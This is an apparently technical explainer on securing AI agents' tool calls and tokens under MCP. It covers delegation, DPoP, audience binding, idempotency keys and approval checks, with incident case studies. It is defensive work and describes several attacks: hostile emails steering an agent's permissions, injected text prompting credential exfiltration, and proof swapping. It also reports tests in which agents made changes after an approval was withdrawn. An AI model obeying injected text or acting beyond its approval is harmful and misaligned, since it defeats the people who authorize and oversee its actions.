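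One attack succeeded. The broker accepts a stolen token if the attacker can also present the victim's workload identity. Dantuluri and Sundi expected this, because their design assumes the infrastructure verifies these identities correctly. An attacker who takes over the machine where the refund agent runs might be able to present both.

The claim that the broker blocks confused-deputy attacks is also too broad, because the broker, like ScopeGate, can't detect a harmful action that the permission allows, such as a refund to a customer who kept the goods.

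### Who decides how narrow the permission is

Attenuation prevents a sub-agent from having more authority than its parent, but the sub-agent can still have more than it needs. Suppose the support agent's model chooses the caveats after reading a hostile email. The email can lead the model to leave out the caveat that limits refunds to order 1182, and the refund agent then gets a valid macaroon for refunds of up to 100 dollars on any order. No signature check can detect this, because the new permission is no broader than the support agent's own.

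The attacker gains no authority that the support agent lacked. But the refund agent was supposed to be safer than the support agent because it could do less, and now an attacker can exploit the broader permission through any other hostile text the refund agent reads.

Models tend to grant too much even without an attacker. Xiong, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *ClawArena-Team*, had twelve models each manage a team of sub-agents through 41 office and technical scenarios. The managing model chose each sub-agent's tools and files. The benchmark measured permission precision for files as

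files the sub-agent opened ÷ files it was allowed to open.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 49.2%, so its sub-agents could open about twice as many files as they used. Xiong and colleagues found that extra access didn't help the agents complete more tasks. The measure is imperfect because a sub-agent may open a file it doesn't need or overlook one it does, but the pattern held for every model.

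Training can improve these choices. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) used a model to generate 2,871 usable examples of delegation from Agent Skills, which are packages of instructions that describe how to do a task and which files and tools each step needs. Training Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on these examples raised its file precision on the same benchmark from 35.4% to 59.5% and its task completion rate from 45.0% to 56.6%. The benchmark contains no attacker, so the results don't show how the model would choose permissions after reading a hostile email.

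Software can instead calculate the sub-agent's permission. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the infrastructure applies this rule at each handover:

S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ)

The new agent's permissions, S(pᵢ), include only actions that the previous agent may take and the new agent's role allows. If the support agent may read mail, issue refunds and pay the supplier, and the refund role covers only refunds, the refund agent may only issue refunds. The support agent's model can't influence this calculation. However, the refund role covers every order, so the rule alone doesn't limit the refund agent to order 1182.

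Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao add rules about which types of agent may delegate to which others and how long a chain can get. Their software, AGENTCAP, treats any request for a wider permission as malformed. It also checks every link in the chain each time, so a token stops working if someone has revoked any earlier token.

The initial grant of permissions matters most because later steps can't reliably correct it. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested this with DelegateGuard, which requires each new grant to stay within its parent's purpose, data types, operations and destinations. With a narrow initial grant, DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks. When they added one outside web address to that grant "for convenience", 30 attacks succeeded. DelegateGuard still blocked the other 15, which reused a cancelled permission. A static allowlist would have missed those 15 because the destination stays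 on the list after the user cancels the task.

Setting a narrow initial grant requires knowing what the user wants. El Helou, Ryder and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Inspection and Task-Based Access Control in Zero-Trust Agentic AI*, point out that authorization servers normally can't see this. In their system, a model summarizes the user's task from the conversation, and another step checks whether the requested tool suits the task. But the conversation includes earlier tool results, so a hostile email among them could shape the summary, much as hostile text affected the policies that Fei and colleagues tested after a conversation had been compacted. El Helou and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the summary can make permissions too broad or too narrow.

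A safer approach is to set the limits before any model involved in setting them reads untrusted content. *Trident* (2026) describes a system in which a separate model writes the policy from the user's request, the company's rules and the tool descriptions. It never receives emails, tool results or requests from the agent. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to handle a caterer's email and pay the invoice. The policy model can't know the right account yet, so it selects a template that an administrator has written:

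*Permit one payment of at most $5,000 to account θ, if θ comes from a vendor record on file.*

The policy model can lower the limit but can't raise it or write a new template. Once the agent has identified the caterer, ordinary software looks up the account in the company's vendor records and substitutes it for θ. An email announcing new bank details can't change the account, but it can still inflate the amount up to the limit, because the company has no trusted record of what it owes the caterer.

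On a benchmark of 45 tasks that depend on untrusted content, agents using Trident completed 54% to 74% of tasks under attack, depending on the model. No tested attack succeeded when a person reviewed the actions that the policy didn't cover. Some requests are too vague for any policy. If a user says only "do what Jane's email says", there is no reliable way to tell which of the email's instructions the user would have wanted.

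The shop could combine such a template with the rule that every refund needs an open return. When the support agent delegates a refund, software would copy the order number and amount from the return into the macaroon's caveats. A hostile email could then influence only which open return the refund agent handles first.

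## What can an attacker do with a captured agent token?

An attacker who captures a bearer token can do whatever its owner could do with it, until the token expires or someone revokes it. Audience binding limits the damage by making the token work only at the intended server. DPoP, an OAuth method that ties a token to a key, makes a copy useless to anyone without that key. MCP requires audience binding but had not adopted DPoP by late November 2026.

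### Where tokens leak

Both the client and server handle each token, so either can leak it. Model Context Protocol warns of theft from the client's storage and from the server's caches and logs. For example, if the shop's payment gateway records full request headers for debugging, anyone who can read the log can copy the support agent's token.

Attackers can also get tokens from configuration files. Developers often load a local MCP server's credentials from a file, and if someone commits that file to a shared code repository, the credentials are shared too. According to the Model Context Protocol's November 2026 roadmap, existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens, which a client uses to get new access tokens.

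A tool can also return a credential as ordinary data. Customers and employees sometimes paste passwords or keys into support messages. When the support agent opens such a message, the credential enters the model's context and probably the conversation log. An attacker could then use injected text in another message to tell the agent to send the credential to an outside address.

A compromised tool server receives a token with every call, and a malicious one may be able to steal other credentials too. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) describes a flaw in MCP's official Python developer kit that let a malicious server steal credentials by redirecting the login exchange. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 fix the flaw.

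### Why an allowlist accepts the thief

A thief who calls the payment service directly bypasses the permission layer beside the agent. If the shop moves the check to the payment server, the thief can't pay an account that isn't on the list, but can still refund up to 100 dollars on any order, including one placed by an accomplice, and then do the same for the next order.

The check allows these refunds because every value is permitted and the thief's token is identical to the agent's. A list of permitted network addresses could distinguish the thief from the agent, unless the thief can send requests from the shop's own network.

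### Replay at another server

Suppose the shop uses one login service for two tool servers, one for payments and one for shipping labels, and an attacker takes over the shipping server. The agent sends that server its shipping token with every call. If the payment server accepts any valid token from the login service, the attacker can use the shipping token to request a refund from it.

Audience binding prevents this:

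1. When the agent application requests a token, it includes a `resource` parameter with the address of the server it wants to use, such as `https://shipping.example.com/mcp`. An OAuth extension called Resource Indicators (RFC 8707) defines this parameter.
2. The login service writes that address into the token as its audience.
3. Each server compares the audience with its own address and refuses the token if they differ.

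With audience binding, the payment server rejects a token issued for the shipping server. The shipping server still accepts that token from anyone who presents it, so audience binding doesn't prevent replay there.

MCP clients must send the `resource` parameter in both the authorization and token requests, even if the login service doesn't support it. If the login service ignores the parameter, the token may not specify an audience. The tool server must then verify in another way that the token was intended for it, or refuse the token.

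**Token passthrough** undoes this protection. Model Context Protocol uses the term for a tool server that accepts a client's token without checking that it was meant for that server, and then forwards the same token to another service. Suppose the shop's payment server forwards the agent's token to the payment company's own interface. This causes several problems:

- The agent's token also works at the payment company directly. Anyone who captures it can skip the tool server and its 100-dollar ceiling.
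- A thief with a token stolen elsewhere can send it through the tool server. The payment company may then trust the request because it appears to come from the shop's server.
- The payment company's logs can attribute requests to the wrong party, which makes a theft harder to investigate.

MCP therefore forbids tool servers from forwarding the tokens they receive or accepting tokens issued for anyone else. If a tool server needs another service, it acts as an OAuth client and gets a separate token from that service's authorization server. A thief who captures the agent's token then has to go through the tool server, which can enforce the ceiling.

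Because of the ban, the tool server now stores a second set of tokens. A server with a thousand customers may hold a thousand tokens for the service behind it, and an attacker who breaks in can take them all. The ban is still worthwhile, but it makes securing those tokens more important.

A tool server can also create a new bearer credential by accident. The July 2026 revision of MCP removed sessions, so a server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping cart, returns an identifier called a state handle. The client sends the handle back as an ordinary argument. If the server looks up the cart by its handle alone, anyone who finds the handle in a log can change the cart. MCP forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication and recommends storing each cart under both the handle and the user ID from the verified token.

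### How DPoP ties a token to a key

DPoP stands for Demonstrating Proof of Possession. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, the standard also known as RFC 9449, define it for clients that hold a pair of keys. The private key stays with the client and signs messages, and anyone with the public key can verify the signatures. The client uses the keys as follows:

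1. When it requests a token, it sends a DPoP proof, which is a short signed message that includes the public key.
2. The authorization server calculates a thumbprint of that key (a hash that identifies it) and stores the thumbprint in the token, in a field called `jkt`. The authorization server can also provide the thumbprint when the resource server asks about the token.
3. For every later request, the client signs a new proof and sends it along with the token.

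The signed part of a proof contains these fields:

| Field | Content | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| `jti` | A random identifier for this proof | A second use of the proof, if the server remembers identifiers |
| `htm` | The HTTP method, such as POST | Use with another method |
| `htu` | The address of the request, without any query string | Use at another address |
| `iat` | The time when the client created the proof | Use long afterwards |
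| `ath` | A hash of the access token | Use with a different token |
| `nonce` | A recent value from the server, if the server supplied one | Proofs that someone prepared in advance |

Fett and colleagues list twelve checks and let servers perform them in any order. In the listed order, with related checks combined, the server makes sure that:

1. The request has a single, well-formed proof with all the required fields.
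2. The proof is labelled as a DPoP proof, so that a signed message made for another purpose can't replace it, and uses an acceptable signature method.
3. The signature matches the public key in the proof, and the proof doesn't contain a private key.
4. The method and address match those of the request.
5. The nonce matches, if the server supplied one.
6. The creation time is recent enough.
7. The hash matches the access token, and the public key matches the thumbprint in that token.

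A thief who has only the token can generate a new key pair and sign a proof that passes the first six steps. The proof fails at step 7 because the token contains the thumbprint of the client's key.

A server can perform all twelve checks and still accept the same proof twice, because storing proof identifiers is a separate, optional measure.

**Server nonces** address a different weakness, which is that the client chooses a proof's creation time. Someone who briefly controls the client can therefore sign proofs dated in the future. Fett and colleagues describe a bank employee who prepares proofs on a bank computer and uses them later on another machine, outside the bank's audit controls. Similarly, a malicious software package on the support agent's machine could prepare proofs for the coming night and send them to an attacker along with the token.

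The server supplies an unpredictable value, the nonce, and requires it in later proofs, so an attacker can't prepare a valid proof before the server issues the nonce. If a proof lacks the current nonce, the server rejects the request and supplies one, and the client has to try again. The server can avoid this extra exchange by including the next nonce in a successful response. Clients may use a nonce more than once, so a nonce alone doesn't make a proof single-use.

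DPoP can't protect a client while an attacker controls it. Even if the private key can't be copied out of its hardware module, malicious code can use the module to sign new proofs while the client is online. If an agent can run shell commands, its key should at least be stored where those commands can't read it.

A thief may also be able to use a stolen DPoP token without a proof if any server that accepts the shop's tokens doesn't check proofs. A server that supports both DPoP and bearer tokens must refuse a DPoP token that arrives without a proof, but an older server that doesn't support DPoP will probably ignore the thumbprint and accept the token as a bearer token.

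### A token captured at 10:00:00

Suppose the support agent calls the payment server at 10:00:00. A gateway logs the request's headers, and an attacker who can read the log copies the token and the proof. At 10:00:20 the attacker sends them again. The token is valid until 10:10:00, and the payment server accepts proofs for 60 seconds after their creation.

| Protection | At the payment server | At another server that uses the same login service |
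|---|---|---|
| Bearer token only | Accepted | Accepted |
| Audience binding | Accepted | Refused, because the audience differs |
| DPoP | Accepted, if the method and address are the same | Refused, because the address in the proof differs |
| DPoP with identifiers remembered | Refused, because the server has already seen this proof | Refused, because the address in the proof differs |

The last column assumes that the other server checks what each protection requires.

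Under plain DPoP, the attack works at 10:00:20 because the proof is genuine and only 20 seconds old. At 10:01:01 the server would reject the proof as too old, while a bearer token would keep working for almost nine more minutes. If the attacker had copied only the token, DPoP would have stopped the attack immediately. Tokens stolen from a database usually come without fresh proofs, so DPoP is more useful against those thefts than this example suggests.

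Adding a nonce to plain DPoP wouldn't necessarily change the result, because the nonce from 10:00:00 may still be current at 10:00:20. The server has to remember identifiers, and the details matter:

- **How long to remember.** The server should keep an identifier until the proof can no longer pass the time check. If it tolerates clocks that run ten seconds fast, a proof can arrive at 10:00:00 with a creation time of 10:00:10 and remain acceptable until 10:01:10. Deleting the identifier after 60 seconds would leave a ten-second gap.
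- **Where to remember.** Large services run several copies of a server behind one address. If there are *n* copies with separate memories and requests reach them at random, a replayed proof gets through on the first attempt with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*. With four copies, this is 75%. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that strict single use may not be feasible without shared memory.
- **Which request arrives first.** An attacker who controls the gateway can hold back the agent's request and use its proof first. The server would then accept the attacker's request and refuse the agent's.

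Remembering identifiers also doesn't stop the agent from repeating a refund with a new proof. The service needs a separate check for repeated actions.

### One address for every tool

DPoP's protection depends on different actions having different addresses, as they do in many web services. If reading an order uses `GET /orders/1182` and refunding it uses `POST /refunds`, a proof for the first request fails for the second.

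MCP servers don't. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires each server to provide a single address for all messages, and clients must send every message there as a POST request. The tool's name appears in the body and in a header called `Mcp-Name`, but DPoP covers neither. An attacker can therefore attach the proof from a harmless lookup to a refund:

| Part of the request | Agent's call | Attacker's call | Does the proof cover it? |
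|---|---|---|---|
| Method | POST | POST | Yes |
| Address | `https://payments.example.com/mcp` | `https://payments.example.com/mcp` | Yes |
| Access token | The agent's token | The agent's token | Yes |
| `Mcp-Name` header | `get_order` | `issue_refund` | No |
| Arguments in the body | Order 1182 | Order 1190, 90 dollars | No |

MCP servers must check that the header matches the body, but this doesn't stop an attacker with a captured token, who writes both. Optional headers repeat particular arguments so that gateways can route and inspect requests without reading the body, but the attacker can make these match too.

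If the payment server remembers identifiers, the swap works only when the attacker's request arrives before the agent's. Someone who controls the gateway can arrange that, unlike someone who reads an old log. HTTPS keeps outsiders from reading or changing the request on its way to the gateway, but it doesn't protect the request from the gateway itself, which has to decrypt the request to inspect it.

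Fett and colleagues left the body and most headers out of the proof because web software often reformats messages in transit, and the two sides would struggle to agree on what to sign. They allow extensions, so a client could add a hash of the body to its proofs if the server supports the same extension. A simpler measure is to run two MCP servers at different addresses, one for reading orders and one for making refunds. A proof for the first then fails at the second, and the shop can also issue a separate token for each.

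### Mutual TLS and short lifetimes

Mutual TLS is another way to tie a token to a key. TLS is the encryption behind HTTPS, and normally only the server presents a certificate. With mutual TLS, the client also presents one and proves that it holds the matching private key when it opens the connection. The authorization server ties the token to the client's certificate, and the resource server refuses the token if the connection uses a different certificate.

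In the example, the attacker can't use the captured token at 10:00:20 because opening a new connection requires the private key. The headers also contain no proof that the attacker could copy. The connection protects the whole message, including the tool name and its arguments, although a gateway that decrypts the traffic can still change them.

Fett and colleagues say mutual TLS protects against replay and altered messages better than DPoP does. They designed DPoP partly because client certificates work poorly in browsers. The shop's support agent runs on a server, so it avoids this problem, but someone has to issue and renew its certificate. DPoP is a better fit for applications that run in a browser.

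Short token lifetimes require no keys, and the Model Context Protocol recommends them. They wouldn't have stopped the attack at 10:00:20, since even a one-minute token would still have been valid. If theft is equally likely at any point in a token's life, the thief has half the lifetime left on average, or 30 minutes for a one-hour token. An automated attack can do a lot of damage in that time. But short lifetimes work well against someone who finds a token in last month's log or an old backup.

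Short-lived access tokens give little protection if the attacker steals the refresh token. For clients that have no credential of their own, MCP requires rotation, in which every refresh produces a new refresh token and invalidates the previous one. If the attacker uses a stolen refresh token first, the real client's next refresh fails. The login service can then tell that two parties hold the same token and can revoke access for both.

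With DPoP, the authorization server ties a refresh token to the client's key if the client has no credential of its own. A client that has a credential must use it when it refreshes, so a stolen refresh token alone isn't enough. An attacker who steals both can request new tokens until the owner revokes the refresh token or changes the credential.

### Has MCP adopted DPoP?

By late November 2026, MCP had not adopted DPoP. The list of changes for MCP's July 2026 revision includes several on authorization, such as the rules on issuers, but none on DPoP. In August, Model Context Protocol (2026) announced plans to finalize a DPoP specification and encourage its use. The roadmap of 16 November still listed this work as unfinished, and the responsible working group was still forming. A 26 November copy of MCP's index of proposals contained no accepted or final DPoP proposal.

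The next release is due on 30 March 2027, and proposals have to be ready by mid-January. DPoP could miss that deadline. The maintainers also describe the roadmap as their current thinking, not a commitment. DPoP might arrive sooner as an optional extension, but developers would have to check whether each client and server supports it.

Mutual TLS is not yet a common feature of the Model Context Protocol either. The protocol's authorization group treats it as out of scope and leaves it to the group that works on transports.

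A company that controls the agent, the tool server and the login service can already use DPoP or mutual TLS among them. A tool server built to work with any MCP client can't rely on the client to support either. For now, such a server can verify each token's audience, request short-lived tokens and limit what each token can do.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025

Businesses use Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent, to talk to potential customers. To do this, Drift connects to services such as Salesforce, where businesses keep customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports Google's investigation of an attacker who used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from many of these businesses. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

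The theft began months before anyone noticed it:

- **March to June 2025.** The attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, and downloaded material from several repositories. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* gives these dates from the company's own statement.
- **Afterwards.** The attacker entered the cloud environment where Drift ran and took the OAuth tokens for its customers' integrations.
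- **8 August.** By this date, the attacker was using the tokens at Salesforce.
- **9 August.** The attacker used tokens for another integration, Drift Email, to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.
- **20 August.** Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce.
- **28 August.** Google's investigators advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

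At Salesforce, the attacker first counted the records of each type, then exported data about users and support cases. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the main purpose was to find more credentials. The attacker searched the exported data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases were useful to search because people had pasted secrets into them, so one set of stolen tokens could lead to others.

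The attacker deleted the query jobs to hide this activity, but the logs remained. Larsen and colleagues found no vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform, and their account doesn't mention any manipulation of the chat agent's model. Salesforce received valid tokens and returned the data those tokens allowed.

Audience binding would not have stopped this, because the attacker used the tokens at the services they were meant for. Short-lived access tokens would have made little difference if the attacker could also use the refresh tokens. DPoP would have helped only if the attacker could not take the private keys from Drift's cloud environment. CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into that environment or why it contained the tokens, so it's hard to know whether a private key would have been safer there than the tokens were.

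Restricting the tokens to Drift's own network addresses would probably have blocked some of the attack. The addresses that Larsen and colleagues published include many exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A legitimate integration has no obvious reason to connect to Salesforce through Tor.

### Two cases from 2026

In April 2026 the web hosting company Vercel disclosed a breach that began at Context.ai, a supplier of AI agents. Arcade (2026), a company that sells authorization software for agents, describes the product involved as a discontinued office suite that let users connect AI agents to outside applications. The suite's cloud environment still held users' OAuth tokens, and attackers stole at least some of them. According to Assured (2026), which cites Vercel's incident report, the attackers used a stolen token to get into a Vercel employee's Google Workspace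 account. From there they reached internal systems and sensitive data.

How the attack began is less certain. According to NHIMG, the security company Hudson Rock found that malware took a Context.ai employee's Google login and several service keys in February. Trend Micro reports that the malware also stole OAuth tokens. But as of 21 April, Context.ai had not disclosed how the attackers entered its cloud environment, so the malware is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

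Context.ai told one customer about the intrusion in March and learned only from Vercel's investigation that the intrusion had affected more customers. According to Trend Micro, attacks with OAuth tokens rarely trigger standard detection because they use permissions that an application legitimately has. If Context.ai had revoked and deleted the tokens when it discontinued the office suite, the attackers could not have taken working tokens from that environment.

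The other case involved an MCP server directly. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) summarizes the incident report of Mittwald, a German web host whose MCP server let customers manage their hosting accounts through AI assistants. An attacker used a flaw in the server to read the session tokens of customers who used it. A session token keeps a user logged in, so the attacker compromised 56 customer projects without needing passwords. Mittwald believes the attacker used AI tools, but its only published evidence is the timing of entries in its logs.

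If a flaw exposes stored tokens, the damage depends on what the server needs them for. A server that only has to recognize a customer's token can store a hash of it, which an attacker can't use to log in. A server that presents the token to another service on the customer's behalf needs the token itself. It can encrypt the stored tokens, but it must be able to decrypt them while running, so an attacker who takes control of the server can decrypt them too.

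## What stops an approved tool call from running twice or too late?

An approved refund can run twice without anyone stealing a token, for example when the first attempt succeeds but the agent never receives the confirmation and tries again. To prevent this, the permission layer has to keep a lasting record of each approval, and the payment service has to recognise a repeated request. The facts behind an approval can also change before the refund runs, so the service should check the approval again when it moves the money.

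### Three ways a refund can go wrong

Suppose an employee approves a 40-dollar refund on order 1182 at 10:00. The customer could get too much money in three ways:

- **Repeated message.** A faulty network device or an attacker delivers the same request to the payment server again, byte for byte.
- **Repeated action.** The refund succeeds, but the response gets lost. The model writes a new call for the same refund, and the application sends it as a new message.
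- **Outdated approval.** The approved call waits in a queue. The customer withdraws the return at 10:03, and the refund runs at 10:04.

All three can happen by accident, or an attacker can cause them deliberately, for instance by withholding a response until the agent retries.

### Signing each message

A signature can stop repeated messages. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification for software that sits between agents and tool servers, describes one method. The sender adds the current time and a nonce to each message, then computes an HMAC code over everything with a secret key. Here the nonce is a random value that the sender creates for a single message, whereas in DPoP the server supplies it. The receiver performs these steps in order:

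1. It rejects the message if the timestamp is more than five minutes old.
2. It rejects the message if it has already seen the nonce within those five minutes.
3. It recomputes the HMAC code and rejects the message if the codes differ.
4. It stores the nonce and accepts the message.

If the receiver checked only the timestamp, a copied message would keep working for up to five minutes. Checking a nonce as well prevents that reuse, and the timestamp lets the receiver delete old nonces instead of storing them forever.

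The receiver stores the nonce last because, if it stored the nonce before checking the code, an attacker could copy the nonce into a forged message, deliver that first, and make the receiver refuse the real one. But storing the nonce last means that two copies arriving together could both pass step 2 before either reaches step 4. The receiver therefore has to check the nonce again and store it in a single indivisible operation.

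The specification's text calls for a separator between the signed fields, but its formula leaves the separator out. Developers should follow the text, because without a separator an attacker could move the first character of the nonce to the end of the message. The authentication code would still match and the nonce would look new, so a receiver that ignores stray characters after a message would run the call again.

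*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes similar protection as an addition to MCP. Each side signs with its own private key, so a server can verify an agent's messages but can't forge them. With HMAC, both sides hold the same key, so either could forge the other's messages.

Unlike a DPoP proof, the MCPS signature covers a hash of the whole message, including the tool name and arguments, so a gateway that captured a signed `get_order` call couldn't turn it into a refund. The receiver accepts messages up to 300 seconds old, plus 60 seconds for inaccurate clocks, so it must keep nonces for at least 360 seconds. It must recognise repeats by the nonce rather than by comparing whole messages, because anyone can convert a valid MCPS signature into a second valid one, so a repeated message can differ from the original.

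Sharif submitted MCPS as an individual Internet-Draft in March 2026, and it is not a standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force's record of that version lists no publication stream. A revision from August expires on 22 February 2027. The sample connection in that revision still uses the March 2025 version of MCP, so developers may have to adapt the scheme to the July 2026 version, which removed sessions.

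Neither scheme prevents a repeated action. When the agent asks for the refund again, the application signs the new request with a new nonce, and every check passes.

### When the agent asks again

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, measured how often agents repeat an action. They gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions and left the outcome uncertain in one of four ways. In 39.8% of the 10,152 runs, the agent requested an equivalent action again:

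| What happened after the first request | Runs with an equivalent second request |
|---|---|
| The acknowledgement got lost | 58% |
| The request timed out | 46% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31% |
| Another agent took over, or the agent restarted | 24% |

The agent often has good reason to ask again, because it can't tell whether the action happened. If the first refund had failed, the customer would still be waiting for the money.

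Single-use tokens don't stop an approved call from running twice if the issuer creates a new token when the agent repeats its request. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a user confirms a 500-dollar transfer and the issuer creates a token that works once. The transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement never arrives, so the agent repeats the request. The issuer has a record only that the first token was spent, so it creates another, and a second transfer goes through. In the tests, an issuer of this kind rejected every reused token but created a new one for each of the 4,036 repeated requests.

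Policies on arguments don't stop repeated calls either, since a repeated call contains the same permitted values as the first. In a related test, Progent, which limits tools and their arguments, stopped 89% of unauthorized first calls but none of the repetitions.

CapLease, the system that Xu and colleagues built, counts uses of the user's confirmation instead of uses of a token. It creates one record for each combination of action and confirmation, along with the number of times the action may run. A repeated request gets the existing record back. The record passes through three states:

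1. **Issued.** The user has confirmed the action, and nothing has run yet.
2. **Prepared.** One program has claimed the action and may now contact the tool. If several programs try at once, only one succeeds.
3. **Committed.** The tool has returned a receipt.

The confirmation matters because two identical refunds can both be legitimate. A customer who returns two identical items from order 1182 may be owed 40 dollars twice. The employee confirms each refund separately, so each gets its own record. But if a glitch makes the application assign two confirmation numbers to one click, that click can trigger two refunds.

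CapLease also has to recognise equivalent calls that the model words differently. Rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent calls it missed from 13.9% to 0.9%, and in the tests, the rules never mistook one action for another.

With CapLease and a tool that handles retries correctly, no action ran more often than the user had allowed. An ordinary server database with the same records and states did equally well. This protection therefore requires a database that survives crashes, but not a new kind of token.

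### Creating and storing an idempotency key

The record alone can't settle what to do if the connection fails while an action is in the prepared state. The payment service may or may not have made the refund. An idempotency key lets the permission layer try again safely:

1. Before contacting the payment service, the layer creates the key and saves it with the approval record.
2. It sends the refund request with the key.
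3. The payment service makes the refund and saves the key and the result in the same database transaction.
4. The response gets lost, so the layer sends the request again with the same key.
5. The payment service finds the key and returns the earlier result without moving any money.

The layer has to create the key, because a model that writes a new call is likely to write a new key too. ScopeGate, which only requires that a key be present, would allow that call. CapLease calculates the key as

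k = H(ν ∥ j ∥ tool),

where H is a hash function, ν identifies the approval record, j is the number of the permitted run, and ∥ joins the values together. None of these values changes when the agent tries again, so neither does the key. A hash of the arguments alone would be a poor key, because the customer's two legitimate refunds would share it and the second would never arrive.

Suppose a request uses the key for the 40-dollar refund but specifies 90 dollars. CapLease rejects calls whose arguments don't match the record. The payment service should also reject the request, so it has to store a hash of the arguments with each key. If it returned the earlier result instead, the agent would treat the 90-dollar refund as complete, and if it made the new refund, the key would no longer prevent a second payment.

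The service must also keep each key as long as a retry could arrive. If it deletes keys after a day, an agent that resumes an unfinished task after the weekend could repeat Friday's refund. An approval that expires before its key is deleted prevents this, provided the layer also checks the expiry before a retry.

This only works if the payment service supports idempotency keys. When Xu and colleagues tested a tool that ignored them, some actions ran twice. *HGC* (2026), which describes a way for companies to keep control of agents from different providers, has a stricter rule. Each approval allows one attempt to send the request, and the software marks that attempt as used just before sending. The same request is never sent twice, but if the connection fails, the customer may not get a refund until someone checks. This is sensible for services without idempotency keys, since a missing refund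 is easier to correct than a duplicate one.

### An approval record for one refund

Microsoft's gateway blocks a sensitive call while its approval is pending. The agent then has to make the call again after the employee approves it, and the permission layer has to determine whether the new call is the approved one. A record like this lets it do so:

```
{
  "user": "employee@example.com",
  "tool": "payments/issue_refund",
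  "arguments_sha256": "7c1e...",
  "expires": "10:05:00",
  "single_use_number": "5b20..."
}
```

The hash covers the order number, 1182, and the amount, 4,000 cents. The tool's entry includes its server, because another server might offer a tool with the same name. The layer keeps the record in its own database so that the agent can't edit it. Each field detects a different change:

| What happens after the approval | Field that detects it |
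|---|---|
| An agent working for another employee presents the approval | User |
| The agent calls `pay_merchant` instead | Tool |
| The amount becomes 90 dollars, or the order becomes 1190 | Hash of the arguments |
| The call arrives at 10:06 | Expiry |
| A second call tries to use the approval at 10:03 | Single-use number |

If the first attempt in the last row timed out, the layer should resume that attempt with its saved idempotency key instead of treating the retry as a new refund.

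Two programs can also write the same arguments differently and so get different hashes. Sharif's example is the number 1.0, which JavaScript writes as 1 and Python as 1.0. Both sides therefore need to convert the arguments to one standard form before hashing them. The parsed call that the layer checks must also be the one that runs, as *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) requires.

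The hash doesn't show that the employee understood the request. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) points out that in coding agents, the agent often writes the summary that the user approves. An attacker who controls the agent can show a harmless description while a different action runs. The permission layer should build the approval screen from the arguments it hashes, so that the employee sees "refund 40 dollars on order 1182" regardless of what the model wrote.

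A tool call's effect can change after approval even if its arguments stay the same. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of a call that cancels the unshipped items in an order and refunds them. If one more item ships after the approval, the same call cancels fewer items and refunds less. The paper therefore ties the approval to the calculated result, including the items, the refund amount and the data that must stay unchanged. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* proposes a trial run of risky calls so that the user can approve the effect. For the shop, this favours tools that take an amount as an argument over tools that calculate it.

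### Checking authority when the money moves

At 10:04, after the customer has withdrawn the return, every field in the approval record still matches. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes checking the approval at the moment of commitment, when a service makes a change permanent. The service must find one complete justification for the exact change, consisting of up to five parts:

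- **Grant.** The employee's approval is still in force and covers this refund.
- **Premises.** The facts behind the approval haven't changed, so the return is still open.
- **Dependencies.** Any earlier step, such as a second approval, is complete.
- **Binding.** The request that the service is about to carry out is the approved one.
- **Eligibility.** Nobody has cancelled the task or replaced it with another.

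The same approval has to pass every check before a tool call runs. Suppose one employee approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. Someone then edits the ticket, which becomes version 8. A second employee approves the change for version 8 but later withdraws the approval. A service that runs each check separately finds that the first approval is still in force and that the second is for the current version, so it makes the change even though no approval in force covers version 8.

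Santos-Grueiro found 17 published and fixed vulnerabilities in which an approval didn't cover what ran. Thirteen were in OpenClaw, two in Cursor and two in Claude Code, all of which are agent products. These four show the range:

| Product | What the user approved | What ran | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | A command that runs a script | The script after someone had rewritten it | 2026.3.8 |
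| Cursor | An entry for an MCP server | The entry's command after a later edit | 1.3 |
| OpenClaw | One exact command | The same program with other arguments | 2026.8.1 |
| Claude Code | A plugin at a fixed version of its code | Code from a branch with the same name | 2.1.179 |

In 12 of the 17 cases, the product ran something the approval didn't cover, although nothing had changed between the approval and the action. A hash of the full request would address many of these. The other five, including the first two in the table, also require a check for changes. The cases don't show how common such flaws are, especially since most come from one product.

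Permanent approvals are particularly prone to reuse outside their original context. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) found that when a user permanently allows a type of command, the coding agent Codex saves the beginning of the command but not the task, the project or the reason for the approval. In a later session, a command with the same beginning runs without a new prompt, even in another project.

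#### Do agents notice a withdrawn approval?

Santos-Grueiro tested whether models would stop by themselves. Agents carried out 18 tasks on local services, with a prompt that allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the software withdrew the approval or changed a fact behind it. The agents received no signal, a notice, or a tool for checking the status. The table shows how many runs without a final check completed the task through an unauthorized change:

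| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
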